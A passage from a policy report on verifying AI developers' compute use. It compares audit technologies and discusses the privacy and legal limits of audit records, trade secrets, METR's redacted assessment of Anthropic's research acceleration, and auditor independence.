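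The designs by Cankaya, by Cankaya and colleagues, and by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues fill in many details of the second and third layers. None is yet a complete system that professional attackers could test, so Baker's overall ranking still holds, and an agreement signed soon would have to depend mainly on people.

Relying on insiders to report violations may work better than it sounds, because large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 529 named contributors to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Someone who wanted to defeat a tap or a chip's security would need further accomplices, any of whom might report it. This protection will weaken as AI takes over more of the engineering, and a determined state could restrict the work to a small, closely watched group.

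### Recomputation, proofs and trusted chips compared

| | Recomputation | Zero-knowledge proofs | Trusted chips (TEEs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Cankaya's target is under 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, ideally under 1% | An estimated 2–10% of training cost, plus the proofs | Measured slowdowns of 1–3% for inference and 10–13% for training |
| Time to deploy | Weeks or months is the aim, once engineers have built and tested the parts | About three years to a proof of concept | Available on recent chips; for hardware designed for audits, Petrie and Aarne estimate about four to eight years, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues six to ten |
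| What the auditor learns | Hashes and an agreed answer | Hashes, declared limits, the number of layers and the model's rough size | Whatever the approved software reports |
| Whom the parties must trust | Their own computers, the guards and simple optical parts | The mathematics, a public checking program and the network taps | The chip's manufacturer and whoever controls the keys |

The overhead figures for trusted chips are the most reliable because they come from tests on real machines. Those for proofs are largely estimates, and those for recomputation are a goal. Recomputation also needs storage. Saving the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model after each of 100 steps takes 81 terabytes, which is manageable, but on a long run a developer would probably keep fewer copies and recreate the steps in between. Storing the text of customers' requests is cheap by comparison, at roughly 0.01%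 of the cost of processing them, according to Baker and colleagues.

A domestic regulator willing to trust the chip maker can use TEEs now and has little reason to wait for the other two methods. For rival states, recomputation looks like the better first choice, because each side can rely on its own computers and most of the parts already exist in some form. Its main weakness is that the developer's secrets must enter a room containing the auditor's machines. Proofs would remove the need for that room, and Cankaya would switch to them if they became efficient enough. Recomputation and proofs use much the same hashes and network taps, so states that started with recomputation could keep most of their equipment if they switched.

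## Privacy: what an audit learns about customers and staff

An auditor can rerun a developer's work only if the developer has kept records of it, and much of what those records contain is users' conversations. Cankaya lists the privacy of AI users first among the properties a verification system should have. An audit can also reveal which companies rent chips, what they spend and roughly what they are building. The developer's own researchers appear by name in the log of the jobs they start.

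### What each record gives away

| Record | What it shows directly | What someone could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records | The renter's name, chips and hours | Budget, growth, the start of a big project |
| Power and utilisation readings | How hard the chips worked | Training or inference; at very high sampling rates, details of the model |
| Traffic records | Volume, timing, addresses at the other end | Business partners; sometimes the topic of a conversation |
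| Research job log | Employee, time, code, dataset | Who works on which project, and whose experiments fail |
| Customer inference log | Access key, model, tokens, time | A person's routine and how much they rely on AI |
| Transcripts | Everything the user and the model wrote | Health, beliefs and often identity, even without a name |
| Hashes and signed totals | A fingerprint or a single number | Very little, unless the hashed record is short enough to guess |

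A log can be revealing even without transcripts. One sample entry in Dean and Larsen's scheme links a single user account to 52,000 tokens. That entry is harmless alone, but a year of them would show when the person starts work, when they are awake at night and which weeks they were away. Traffic records can reveal more. In 2025 Microsoft researchers described an attack, Whisper Leak, that identifies the topic of a chatbot conversation from the size and timing of its encrypted packets. An auditor who keeps only hourly totals can't carry out this attack, so privacy depends as much on the level of detail as on the type of record.

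The research log also records the working lives of staff. A developer already has most of this information, but an audit would make it complete and searchable, and managers might use it to rank people. A rival or a foreign intelligence service that obtained the log would know which staff to approach.

The log can also endanger whistleblowers. If an auditor acts on a confidential tip by asking about one obscure job, the company can look up the few people who knew of it. The auditor can hide the tip by asking about 30 jobs at once and choosing the other 29 at random.

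### Searches by a cloud company

American objections to such audits rest mainly on the Constitution. In *Compute Monitoring*, a student note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Lu (2025) argues that the government is allowed to collect objective usage figures from compute providers. But Lu thinks forcing providers to decrypt customers' data may be an unconstitutional search, and forcing them to write the tools to do so is probably compelled speech.

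The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but only by the government. A provider may look through its customers' files for its own reasons. If it does so mainly to help the government, it becomes a government agent and the amendment applies.

Courts have worked out this distinction largely in cases about child abuse images. Federal law requires online platforms to report such images when they find them, but not to search for them. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), an appeals court therefore held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned customers' files. Lu thinks the same reasoning would cover a duty to report training runs that a provider already knows about. It probably would not cover a duty to inspect customers' training data, because no provider is publicly known to do that for its own purposes.

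The cases also matter when an automatic classifier flags a job as undeclared training and an official then opens the customer's files. Appeals courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant to view files that only software has examined. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have allowed it without one, but the Tenth Circuit and the Ninth, which covers California, have not. A Californian regulator would be safer asking the customer for an explanation than opening the files without a warrant.

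### Encryption and the third-party doctrine

An official act counts as a search if it violates an expectation of privacy that the person actually held and that was reasonable. A customer who encrypts data clearly expects privacy. To show that the expectation is reasonable, Lu compares encryption to a locked briefcase and cites lower-court rulings on encrypted files. No court has settled the question for data in the cloud.

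The legal scholar Orin Kerr made the main opposing argument in 2001. He compared encryption to writing in code or a foreign language, and argued that the Fourth Amendment has never protected people from investigators who manage to translate their papers. Lu replies that anyone can learn a language, but nobody can guess a modern key. Kerr's argument also fits compute audits poorly, because it concerns investigators who already have the scrambled text, while an auditor who demands readable records from a provider is asking for access to them.

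The third-party doctrine is a bigger obstacle for customers, because it removes Fourth Amendment protection from information people voluntarily give to someone else. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that police needed no warrant to record the numbers a customer dialled, because the customer had given them to the phone company. Palfrey (2008) concluded that Americans had essentially no such protection once a private company had collected their data and passed it to the state.

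Later rulings have narrowed the third-party doctrine. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), an appeals court protected emails held by an internet provider, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court generally required a warrant for phone companies' location records. Lu concludes that encrypted content would remain protected but that usage logs, payment details and internet addresses probably would not.

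The conclusion about content is persuasive, especially for customers who hold their own encryption keys, but the conclusion about usage logs is less certain. The location records in *Carpenter* were also business records without any content, and the Court protected them because they revealed so much about a person's life. Billing totals for a company with 10,000 chips reveal nothing so intimate, but a complete log of when and how much one person used a chatbot comes closer. The safer course for a regulator is to collect usage figures for large customers but not individuals' logs.

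Providers might try to avoid the issue by writing consent into their terms of service. Courts disagree on whether that works. One federal judge held in 2020 that a user had agreed to Microsoft's scanning by accepting its terms, whereas the court in *Warshak* held that a provider's right of access did not end the customer's privacy. Kerr sides with customers here, arguing that terms of service should be irrelevant to consent. The better test is probably how the customer agreed, because a company whose lawyers negotiated a contract for 10,000 chips has accepted its terms more deliberately than someone who clicked a button to open a chatbot.

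### Compelled speech and forced decryption

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, so providers can object to some reporting duties on their own behalf. Under a 1985 Supreme Court decision, *Zauderer*, the government may require businesses to disclose information that is purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome to provide. A customer's name, which chips it used and for how many hours should easily pass this test, but a provider's opinion on whether the customer's model could assist cyberattacks might not, particularly if the provider can't see the model.

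The same distinction could affect VCADs. A law requiring developers to report GPU-hours would be easier to defend than one requiring them to separate hours spent on capabilities research from all others, because even supporters of that separation find the boundary hard to define. Precise statutory definitions would reduce the risk.

Lu's argument against forced decryption depends on treating computer code as speech, which appeals courts have accepted for some encryption software. If code is speech, Lu reasons, a provider ordered to write a back door would have to express the government's view of privacy and contradict its own promises to customers. Apple used a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a gunman's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, so the court never fully resolved the question.

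The speech theory is the weakest step in Lu's case. Courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function, and several commentators say commercial encryption is functional. Lu replies that a provider's encryption also expresses its public commitment to privacy. But a carmaker that advertises its cars' speed can still be required to fit a speed limiter. Lu's objection that a back door is too broad is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the speech theory. A back door would expose every customer in order to find the few who train dangerous models, and those few could add their own encryption.

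Most of the audit methods described so far need no decryption, because they use chip-hours, power readings or signed totals. The constitutional objections apply mainly to audits that examine transcripts, code or training data. They are also weak against a voluntary VCAD, in which a private auditor works for the company. They would be much stronger for customers if a law required the audit and let officials demand transcripts.

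### The 2024 proposal to identify foreign customers

The US Commerce Department came close to testing these arguments in January 2024, when it proposed a rule for American cloud providers. The rule drew on President Trump's executive order of 2021, which called for identity checks on foreign customers to stop hackers from renting American servers, and President Biden's order of 2023, which added reports on AI training.

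Providers would have had to report any training run they knew of in which a foreign customer trained a large model that could assist malicious cyber activity. Each report would have included the customer's name, address, email addresses, telephone numbers, internet addresses, and means and source of payment. Providers already hold most of this for billing. But they can't tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them, so they would have had to collect information from Americans too.

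The description of the models caused more difficulty. It covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could help with activities such as denial-of-service attacks, social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) or misinformation. Almost any large language model can write a convincing scam email. The draft left the Commerce Secretary to decide which models qualified. Lu objects that a provider might have to examine a customer's data to judge what a model could do. The duty covered only runs the provider knew about, so providers also had a reason to avoid learning about them.

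Lu cites 2021 letters from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation and the Information Technology Industry Council to support the objection that malicious customers can evade the identity checks by lying, using stolen documents, hiding behind shell companies or buying access to accounts that someone else has verified. Honest customers would then give up their privacy while the intended targets escaped. The objection is convincing for small accounts but weaker for frontier training, where officials could investigate each of the few large customers.

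When President Trump rescinded the Biden order in January 2025, he removed the main basis for the reports on AI training. He left his own 2021 order in place, so the identity checks kept their legal basis. In autumn 2025, Lu still described the rule as a draft.

### European data protection law

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to have a legal basis for processing any information about an identifiable person, whether or not that person expected privacy. The regulation has no third-party doctrine, and it covers usage logs as well as content. It protects only people, so a company that rents chips has no rights under it, though the employees named in its account do.

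If EU law or a member state's law required the audit, that law could supply the legal basis for processing personal data, but a Californian or US federal law could not. A developer that joined a voluntary scheme would probably rely on its "legitimate interests", which it would have to weigh against the interests of the people in the records. Consent would seldom work for staff, because employees are rarely free to refuse.

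Even with a legal basis, the audit would have to satisfy several other principles. Necessity means that an auditor who can answer the question from token counts should not read transcripts. Purpose limitation means that a provider that collected data for billing may reuse it only for a compatible purpose, unless a law or the person's consent allows more. It should also stop a manager from using the audit log to appraise staff. Storage limitation means deleting identifiable data once the purpose no longer requires it. The GDPR sets no fixed period, so the audit's designers have to choose one and justify it.

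In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that required telecoms companies to store records of everyone's calls and internet connections for between six months and two years. Its later judgments allow targeted retention, as well as general retention for a limited time in response to a serious threat to national security. These cases do not directly govern AI services, but a duty to log every chatbot user would be open to the same challenge. A duty limited to customers with thousands of chips would look targeted.

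The court has been more flexible about pseudonyms. In September 2025 it held that coded data is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who cannot realistically identify the people behind the codes. The organisation that holds the key must still treat the data as personal. A central body that received only coded reports might therefore have lighter duties than the providers that sent them.

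National employment law can add conditions. In Germany, for instance, a works council has a say over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour, so a developer with German researchers could not simply start logging their computing jobs by name.

### Contracts that leave no transcript

Some customers avoid the problem of stored conversations by paying for zero data retention (ZDR). Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* defines ZDR as a vendor's commitment not to store prompts and responses after processing a request, but warns that the label covers several promises with different conditions. Demand is strong among companies with secrets to protect. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* described growing "paranoia" over customers' intellectual property.

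Dean and Larsen include zero-data-retention (ZDR) work in the compute account but do not require a transcript of it. The log still records whether the output feeds into training. Because a company cannot train on output it does not keep, any job marked both as ZDR and as feeding into training points to an error or a broken contract.

The missing transcripts could cover a lot of compute. In Dean and Larsen's example account, 19% of the company's compute goes to serving customers without training on their data. If half of that were under ZDR contracts, the auditor would have no transcripts for 9.5% of the company's compute, or 16 million GPU-hours a fortnight. That is more than the 6% error Dean and Larsen hope to achieve for the whole audit.

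An auditor can narrow the gap without reading anything, by checking that token counts fit the chip-hours and that payments match the work, and by using electrical measurements such as Kimpson's to flag training disguised as inference. These checks would not expose a developer that ran its research agents through a friendly company's ZDR account. The auditor would have to ask the largest ZDR customers what the work was for, and count it as capabilities research if they refused to answer.

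Dean and Larsen's exception also covers a developer's internal inference. This seems hard to justify, because internal inference has no outside customer to protect and internal agents are what an auditor of AI research wants to examine. Auditors should accept zero data retention (ZDR) only for outside customers whose identity they have confirmed.

Recomputation conflicts with ZDR more directly. Cankaya's auditor receives only hashes, but the developer has to store the readable records for as long as the auditor might ask for them. As a compromise, the auditor could choose its sample within hours, so that the developer could test those records and delete the rest. The contract would have to permit the short delay before deletion, and old records could not be rechecked later with better software.

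Customers can't easily tell whether a provider keeps its promise of zero data retention (ZDR). *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) reports that in November the security company Dragos found evidence of privacy failures at several providers, including on requests marked ZDR. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, then removed 125 services from its ZDR list.

Independent checks are beginning to appear. *Vercel adds audited ZDR label for AI model providers* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the cloud company Vercel will give its zero-data-retention (ZDR) label only to providers whose code, infrastructure and handling of live traffic an outside security firm has examined. The AI company Cohere uses confidential computing so that it can't read customers' data itself, and it plans to publish its serving software so that auditors can confirm that the software doesn't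 log or leak anything (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*).

Compute auditors could use the same approach. If they inspected the serving software and confirmed that it could only answer requests and count tokens, they would need transcripts much less. A single inspection could then check both privacy and compute.

### What each safeguard costs in accuracy

Publishing only aggregate figures protects customers and staff without weakening the audit, as long as the auditor still sees the details. An auditor who also sees only totals cannot trace unexplained computing hours to a particular building.

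A size threshold excludes almost all ordinary users from the audit. On a model with 100 billion parameters, and at the 10% utilisation assumed earlier for inference, the 52,000 tokens in the sample entry would take less than two minutes on one H100. Someone who used that many every day would need more than 90 years to reach 1,000 GPU-hours. But if the threshold applied to each job separately, a developer could hide 10 million GPU-hours of research by splitting it into 20,000 experiments of 500 hours each. The auditor should therefore add up each customer's or research team's jobs before applying the threshold.

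Pseudonyms let an auditor add up a customer's jobs without knowing its name, and the totals lose little accuracy if every provider uses the same pseudonym for the same customer. If a pseudonym is just a hash of an eight-digit company number, anyone could reverse it, because an ordinary computer can hash all 100 million possible numbers within a minute. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, but somebody then has to guard the key. A pseudonym also can't hide a very large customer, because few companies rent 14,600 H100s and their competitors could probably guess which one it was. Pseudonyms work better for staff, because an auditor can sample jobs by employee number and ask for a name only when it needs to interview someone.

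If providers delete records too soon, an auditor can miss a large training run. In the earlier example of a run split into five jobs between January and June, suppose providers delete each record 30 days after the job ends. By the end of June, only the records of the last three jobs remain, and they add up to 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the American threshold. If providers keep the records for 90 days, four jobs remain and the total is 1.2 × 10^26, which is above it. Better still, providers could keep a running total for each large customer for 18 months or more and delete the details much sooner, though the auditor could then no longer check how the total arose.

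A ban on using audit data for other purposes, such as tax, immigration or performance reviews, does not make an audit less accurate. The ban may even improve accuracy, because people have less reason to falsify logs that can't be used against them in other ways. But outsiders can't easily tell when the ban is broken, and a later legislature can repeal it.

### Could monitoring spread to ordinary users?

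Critics fear that a system built to monitor a few huge training runs will end up monitoring everyone. American banking gives this fear some support. Banks must report large cash transactions, and the threshold stayed at $10,000 for more than 50 years while inflation removed over four-fifths of its value. The requirement therefore came to cover transactions worth much less in real terms, without a vote to extend it. A fixed FLOP threshold similarly covers less expensive training runs as chips get cheaper.

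Regulators may also lower the threshold deliberately as algorithms improve. Within a year, about 80 H100s could reach the 10^24 FLOP threshold in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty, and many universities and small companies could rent that many. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, officials could not lower the threshold.

Regulators would threaten ordinary users' privacy more by starting to look for misuse than by lowering the threshold. Limits on training apply to a small number of organisations, but rules against misuse, such as running influence campaigns with an approved model, concern what people ask a model to do, so enforcing them could require evidence about everyone's requests. The 2024 proposal already moved partly in this direction by including misinformation among the harms that made a training run reportable.

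How easily monitoring could expand to new purposes depends on the equipment. A building's power meter or a chip that signs only a FLOP total will never reveal a conversation, even if a future government wants it to. A transcript archive could serve a new purpose as soon as someone changed the rules for searching it. Network taps fall in between. They pass on only hashes, but they sit where customers' traffic is unencrypted, so a modified tap could copy that traffic. Lu recommends limiting both the information that officials may request and the companies covered. Those limits would last longer if regulators also chose equipment that can't collect more than the limits allow.

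## Commercial secrecy: what compute figures give away

A meter that reports only a total protects the developer as well as its customers. Developers want that protection because competitors can combine a few published figures into a fairly accurate description of a model. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek have since published those details for Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, but they had less to protect because they also released the models' weights.

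### From chip counts to training code

A count of a developer's chips gives away the least. Companies advertise their largest clusters, and analysts estimate the rest from suppliers' sales and satellite images. A competitor could use the count to work out the most compute the developer could put into its next model. For example, 500,000 H100s training only that model for 100 days at 40% utilisation could perform about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP. Orders for future chips are more sensitive, because they show how fast that limit will rise and because a supplier who knows how badly a company needs chips can charge more.

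The share of compute spent on research is more revealing, especially alongside the chip count. In the example account from the VCAD proposal, the company used 21% of its compute, or about 35 million GPU-hours every two weeks, to serve customers. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $1.8 billion a year. If the company reported $10 billion in revenue from its models, competitors would know it had plenty of room to cut prices. With frequent reports, competitors might also guess when a large training run had started, for example if the research share jumped from 50% to 66%.

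From the size and date of a run, competitors can guess roughly when a model will appear and how capable it will be, and time their own releases accordingly. The date is worth little once the model is on sale, but the size can still reveal the design. Rearranging the formula for the design estimate gives

active parameters ≈ training FLOP ÷ (6 × tokens)

Dividing the compute of the report's example run by six times its number of training tokens gives 9.6 × 10^25 ÷ (6 × 4 × 10^13), or 400 billion parameters. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and 15.6 trillion tokens for the largest Llama 3.1 model. The same calculation gives 406 billion parameters for that model, which actually has 405 billion.

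A competitor can then estimate what the model costs to run. At 400 billion parameters, the model needs about 8 × 10^11 operations per token. An H100 at 10% utilisation would process about 445,000 tokens an hour, so at $2 per GPU-hour a million tokens would cost about $4.50. The competitor could compare this with the developer's prices.

Estimating the parameter count requires both the FLOP total and the token count. With only the total, a competitor would have to guess how many tokens the developer used per parameter. The Chinchilla study's rule of thumb is about 20, which would give 890 billion parameters, more than twice the true figure. A total metered on the chips may also include repeated calculations, which would inflate the estimate. The 1.28 × 10^26 FLOP in the earlier metering example would imply 533 billion parameters. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token,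 the formula counts only those. For DeepSeek-V3, it would give the 37 billion active parameters and leave out the other 634 billion.

Utilisation shows how efficiently a developer trains. DeepSeek reported that V3's main training run took 2.664 million GPU-hours and 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate from the model's design is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations a second, or 35% of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. (DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, for which the peak is twice as high.) A competitor at 30% would learn that it could do better, though not how. On 500,000 chips, raising utilisation from 35% to 40% adds as much computing power as another 71,000 chips, so even knowing that improvement is possible has some value.

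Code and data are the most valuable secrets, because a competitor can copy them. The VCAD job log names a script and a dataset for each research job, so it is far more sensitive than the percentages calculated from it. Even records of failed experiments would help a competitor avoid repeating those experiments.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let it study internal records to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

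METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). According to METR's report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic supplied metrics on pretraining (the initial training on text) and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

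METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't public. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR freely published its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss,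 but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

### What a reader can still check

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

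Readers can compare these results and see how much they depend on METR's choices, but they can't test the unreleased models. This is a serious gap because, as Mowshowitz points out, the released models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Outsiders will be able to check some of the scores if Anthropic eventually releases the other models.

Readers have less evidence about what caused the acceleration. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. A compute auditor would particularly want to confirm this, but would need Anthropic's compute records to do so. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. Other experts might interpret the evidence differently,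 so they would need to see it even if they trusted METR completely. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

### Genuine secrets and convenient ones

Anthropic has a reasonable case for many of the redactions. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster. For a company that wants the whole industry to slow down, this is a safety reason as well as a commercial one. The argument is strongest for redacting evidence about which changes to training helped most. Chan and Huamani (2026) also report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited the scrutiny just before its planned stock-market listing. An unwelcome finding at that point could have been expensive.

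Commercial secrecy does not explain everything Anthropic left out. Its public risk report in August stated that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, an unpublished version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Knowing that Anthropic was unsure would not help a competitor train a better model, but it mattered to the public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

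An auditor can judge a proposed redaction by asking whether the information would help a competitor do something it can't do now. If so, the auditor should look for a less precise version that still answers the public's question. For the August report, one more sentence about the uncertainty would have been enough.

METR found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and assessed five redactions one by one for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). But a company can avoid such a review by leaving evidence out of its report instead of redacting it. Anthropic's February report on automated research had no specific redactions for METR (2026) to comment on, but it relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including a staff survey. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published that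 evidence. An auditor's instructions should therefore cover omissions as well as redactions.

### What trade secret law protects

American and European law protect information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Training code and most utilisation figures easily qualify, but a chip total that anyone can estimate from suppliers' accounts may not.

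Trade secret law protects against theft and breach of confidence but not deduction, so a competitor that works out a parameter count from two published figures has broken no law. It also does not give a company a general right to refuse a regulator's lawful demand. American law protects people who confidentially disclose a secret to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law.

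Companies have a stronger argument against laws that make them publish. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property, which the government may not take for public use without compensation. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data on its pesticides. The outcome depended on whether the law guaranteed confidentiality when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, it did so for data marked as trade secrets, so disclosing those data could be a taking. After 1978, Monsanto knew that the agency could disclose the data and submitted them anyway in exchange for a licence, so it had no claim to compensation for those data. Even for a taking, the usual remedy was compensation rather than an order to keep the data secret.

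A legislature may need to do more than announce in advance which compute figures it will publish. Monsanto received a licence in return for its data, but an American AI developer generally needs no licence to train or sell a model. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special government benefit comparable to Monsanto's licence. In 2002, a federal appeals court also struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made each cigarette brand's ingredients public. A developer would argue that its training methods are comparable to those ingredients.

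The argument is much weaker against a rule that requires only a percentage or a FLOP range, because the company would struggle to show that publication destroyed anything of value. It is weaker still if the figures go only to a regulator who keeps them secret. A law that forced developers to publish the scripts and datasets in their job logs would carry the greatest legal risk.

California's SB 53 allows developers to redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as they can without defeating its purpose, and keep the original text for five years, so the attorney general could examine a suspicious redaction later. But nobody outside the company has to approve a redaction beforehand, and the developer doesn't have to say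 whether its conclusions depend on what it removed. METR's agreement with Anthropic was stricter on that point.

The EU AI Act relies more on confidential reporting. Providers of general-purpose models must record the compute used in training and give the figure to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Some open models that pose no systemic risk are exempt. Article 78 requires officials and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and source code, with exceptions such as exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, and must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it. A company that fears a leak will also point out that Article 78 can't undo the disclosure once a competitor has read the information.

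### Developers that have resisted disclosure

The AI company xAI tested the takings argument in December 2025, when it sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It said the law would destroy its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had described its secrets only in general terms. A developer that objects to a compute disclosure would likewise have to show which figure is secret and how a competitor would use it.

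On 27 November a UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's report. Pip White refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), saying that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that leaving it out made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

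The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied by letter the same day. He accepted the case against publication but argued that Anthropic could still show the report to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Mowshowitz similarly wants the US Congress to subpoena the report.

Byrne is right that a reason for keeping something from competitors is not automatically a reason for keeping it from Parliament. But Anthropic has some grounds for caution. In 2018 another Commons committee made an American app developer visiting London hand over internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed, then published about 250 pages of them. Parliamentary privilege would also make it very hard for a company to sue over such a disclosure. A reading room from which members could take no copies would reduce the risk.

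AI companies have accepted such arrangements in court cases. In 2024, authors suing OpenAI for copyright infringement agreed to inspect its training data on a computer with no internet connection, in a secured room where they could not use recording devices.

### Ways to disclose less

| Remedy | What it hides from competitors | What it costs in scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor bound to confidentiality | Nearly everything except the conclusion | The public must trust the auditor's judgment |
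| Full report to a regulator, summary to the public | The details | Independent experts can't test the evidence |
| Ranges instead of exact figures | Exact model size and costs | Small changes become invisible |
| Delayed publication | Current plans and release dates | The public learns of a problem late |

The METR case shows how much harm a confidentiality duty can do when only one auditor sees the evidence. If a regulator also receives the full report, a second group of experts can disagree with the auditor, and the regulator can demand more records, which a private auditor can't. However, the regulator needs secure systems to hold the evidence and staff who can understand it.

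Ranges work well for FLOP totals if their limits match the legal thresholds. Suppose the developer in the example stated only that its run took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The public would know that the run had crossed the European threshold but not the American one. A competitor that knew the token count could conclude only that the model had between 42 and 417 billion active parameters. A range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 would reveal more about the model's size and leave it unclear whether the run had crossed the American threshold.

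Delayed publication works well for information that soon loses its value, such as the dates of a training run, which can do the developer little harm six months after the model's release. But it works poorly for enforcing a cap on research, since a company could exceed the limit for months before anyone outside knew. A sensible compromise would be to give a regulator the exact figures immediately, publish ranges soon afterwards and release the exact FLOP total later. The code and data could stay with the company, where an auditor would inspect them or use a method that reveals only the answer to an agreed question.

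### Who pays and admits the auditor

All these remedies depend on an auditor willing to report bad news. METR relies on donations and took no payment from Anthropic, so in one respect it is more independent than a financial auditor paid by its client. But Anthropic supplied free tokens for the assessment, and METR acknowledges that AI companies have also given it access and tokens that it uses for its own research and engineering. If a company withdrew such access, an evaluator that depends on it would find its work harder.

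Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't hold Anthropic to account because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. Gyges also cites METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparably close ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

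The criticism that METR lacked authority is convincing, because it could not compel Anthropic to produce or publish a record. The claim that METR is too close to Anthropic is harder to defend, because in November METR publicly questioned the company's account of its own threshold shortly before the planned listing. Still, that episode can't show what would happen if an evaluator found something that Anthropic was determined to hide.

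According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a consulting firm that announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Anthropic's models to corporate customers. Accenture's commercial interest deserves at least as much scrutiny as METR's social ties.

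Financial auditing offers some remedies. After the Enron scandal, Congress barred auditors of listed companies from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, required the lead partner to change every five years, and created a public board to inspect audit firms. A regulator could impose similar rules on compute auditors. It could also pay them from a levy on developers, so that no developer chose or paid its own auditor. But strict rules would shrink the pool of auditors, because many people who understand frontier training have worked at a frontier company or have friends who do.

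### The auditor as a route for theft

An auditor who works for several developers holds secrets about each that the others would like to learn. METR, a small nonprofit, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A thief might find it easier to attack METR than those five companies.

In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had targeted it twice. In March, someone stole an access key for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident, but it considered both near misses and increased its spending on security.

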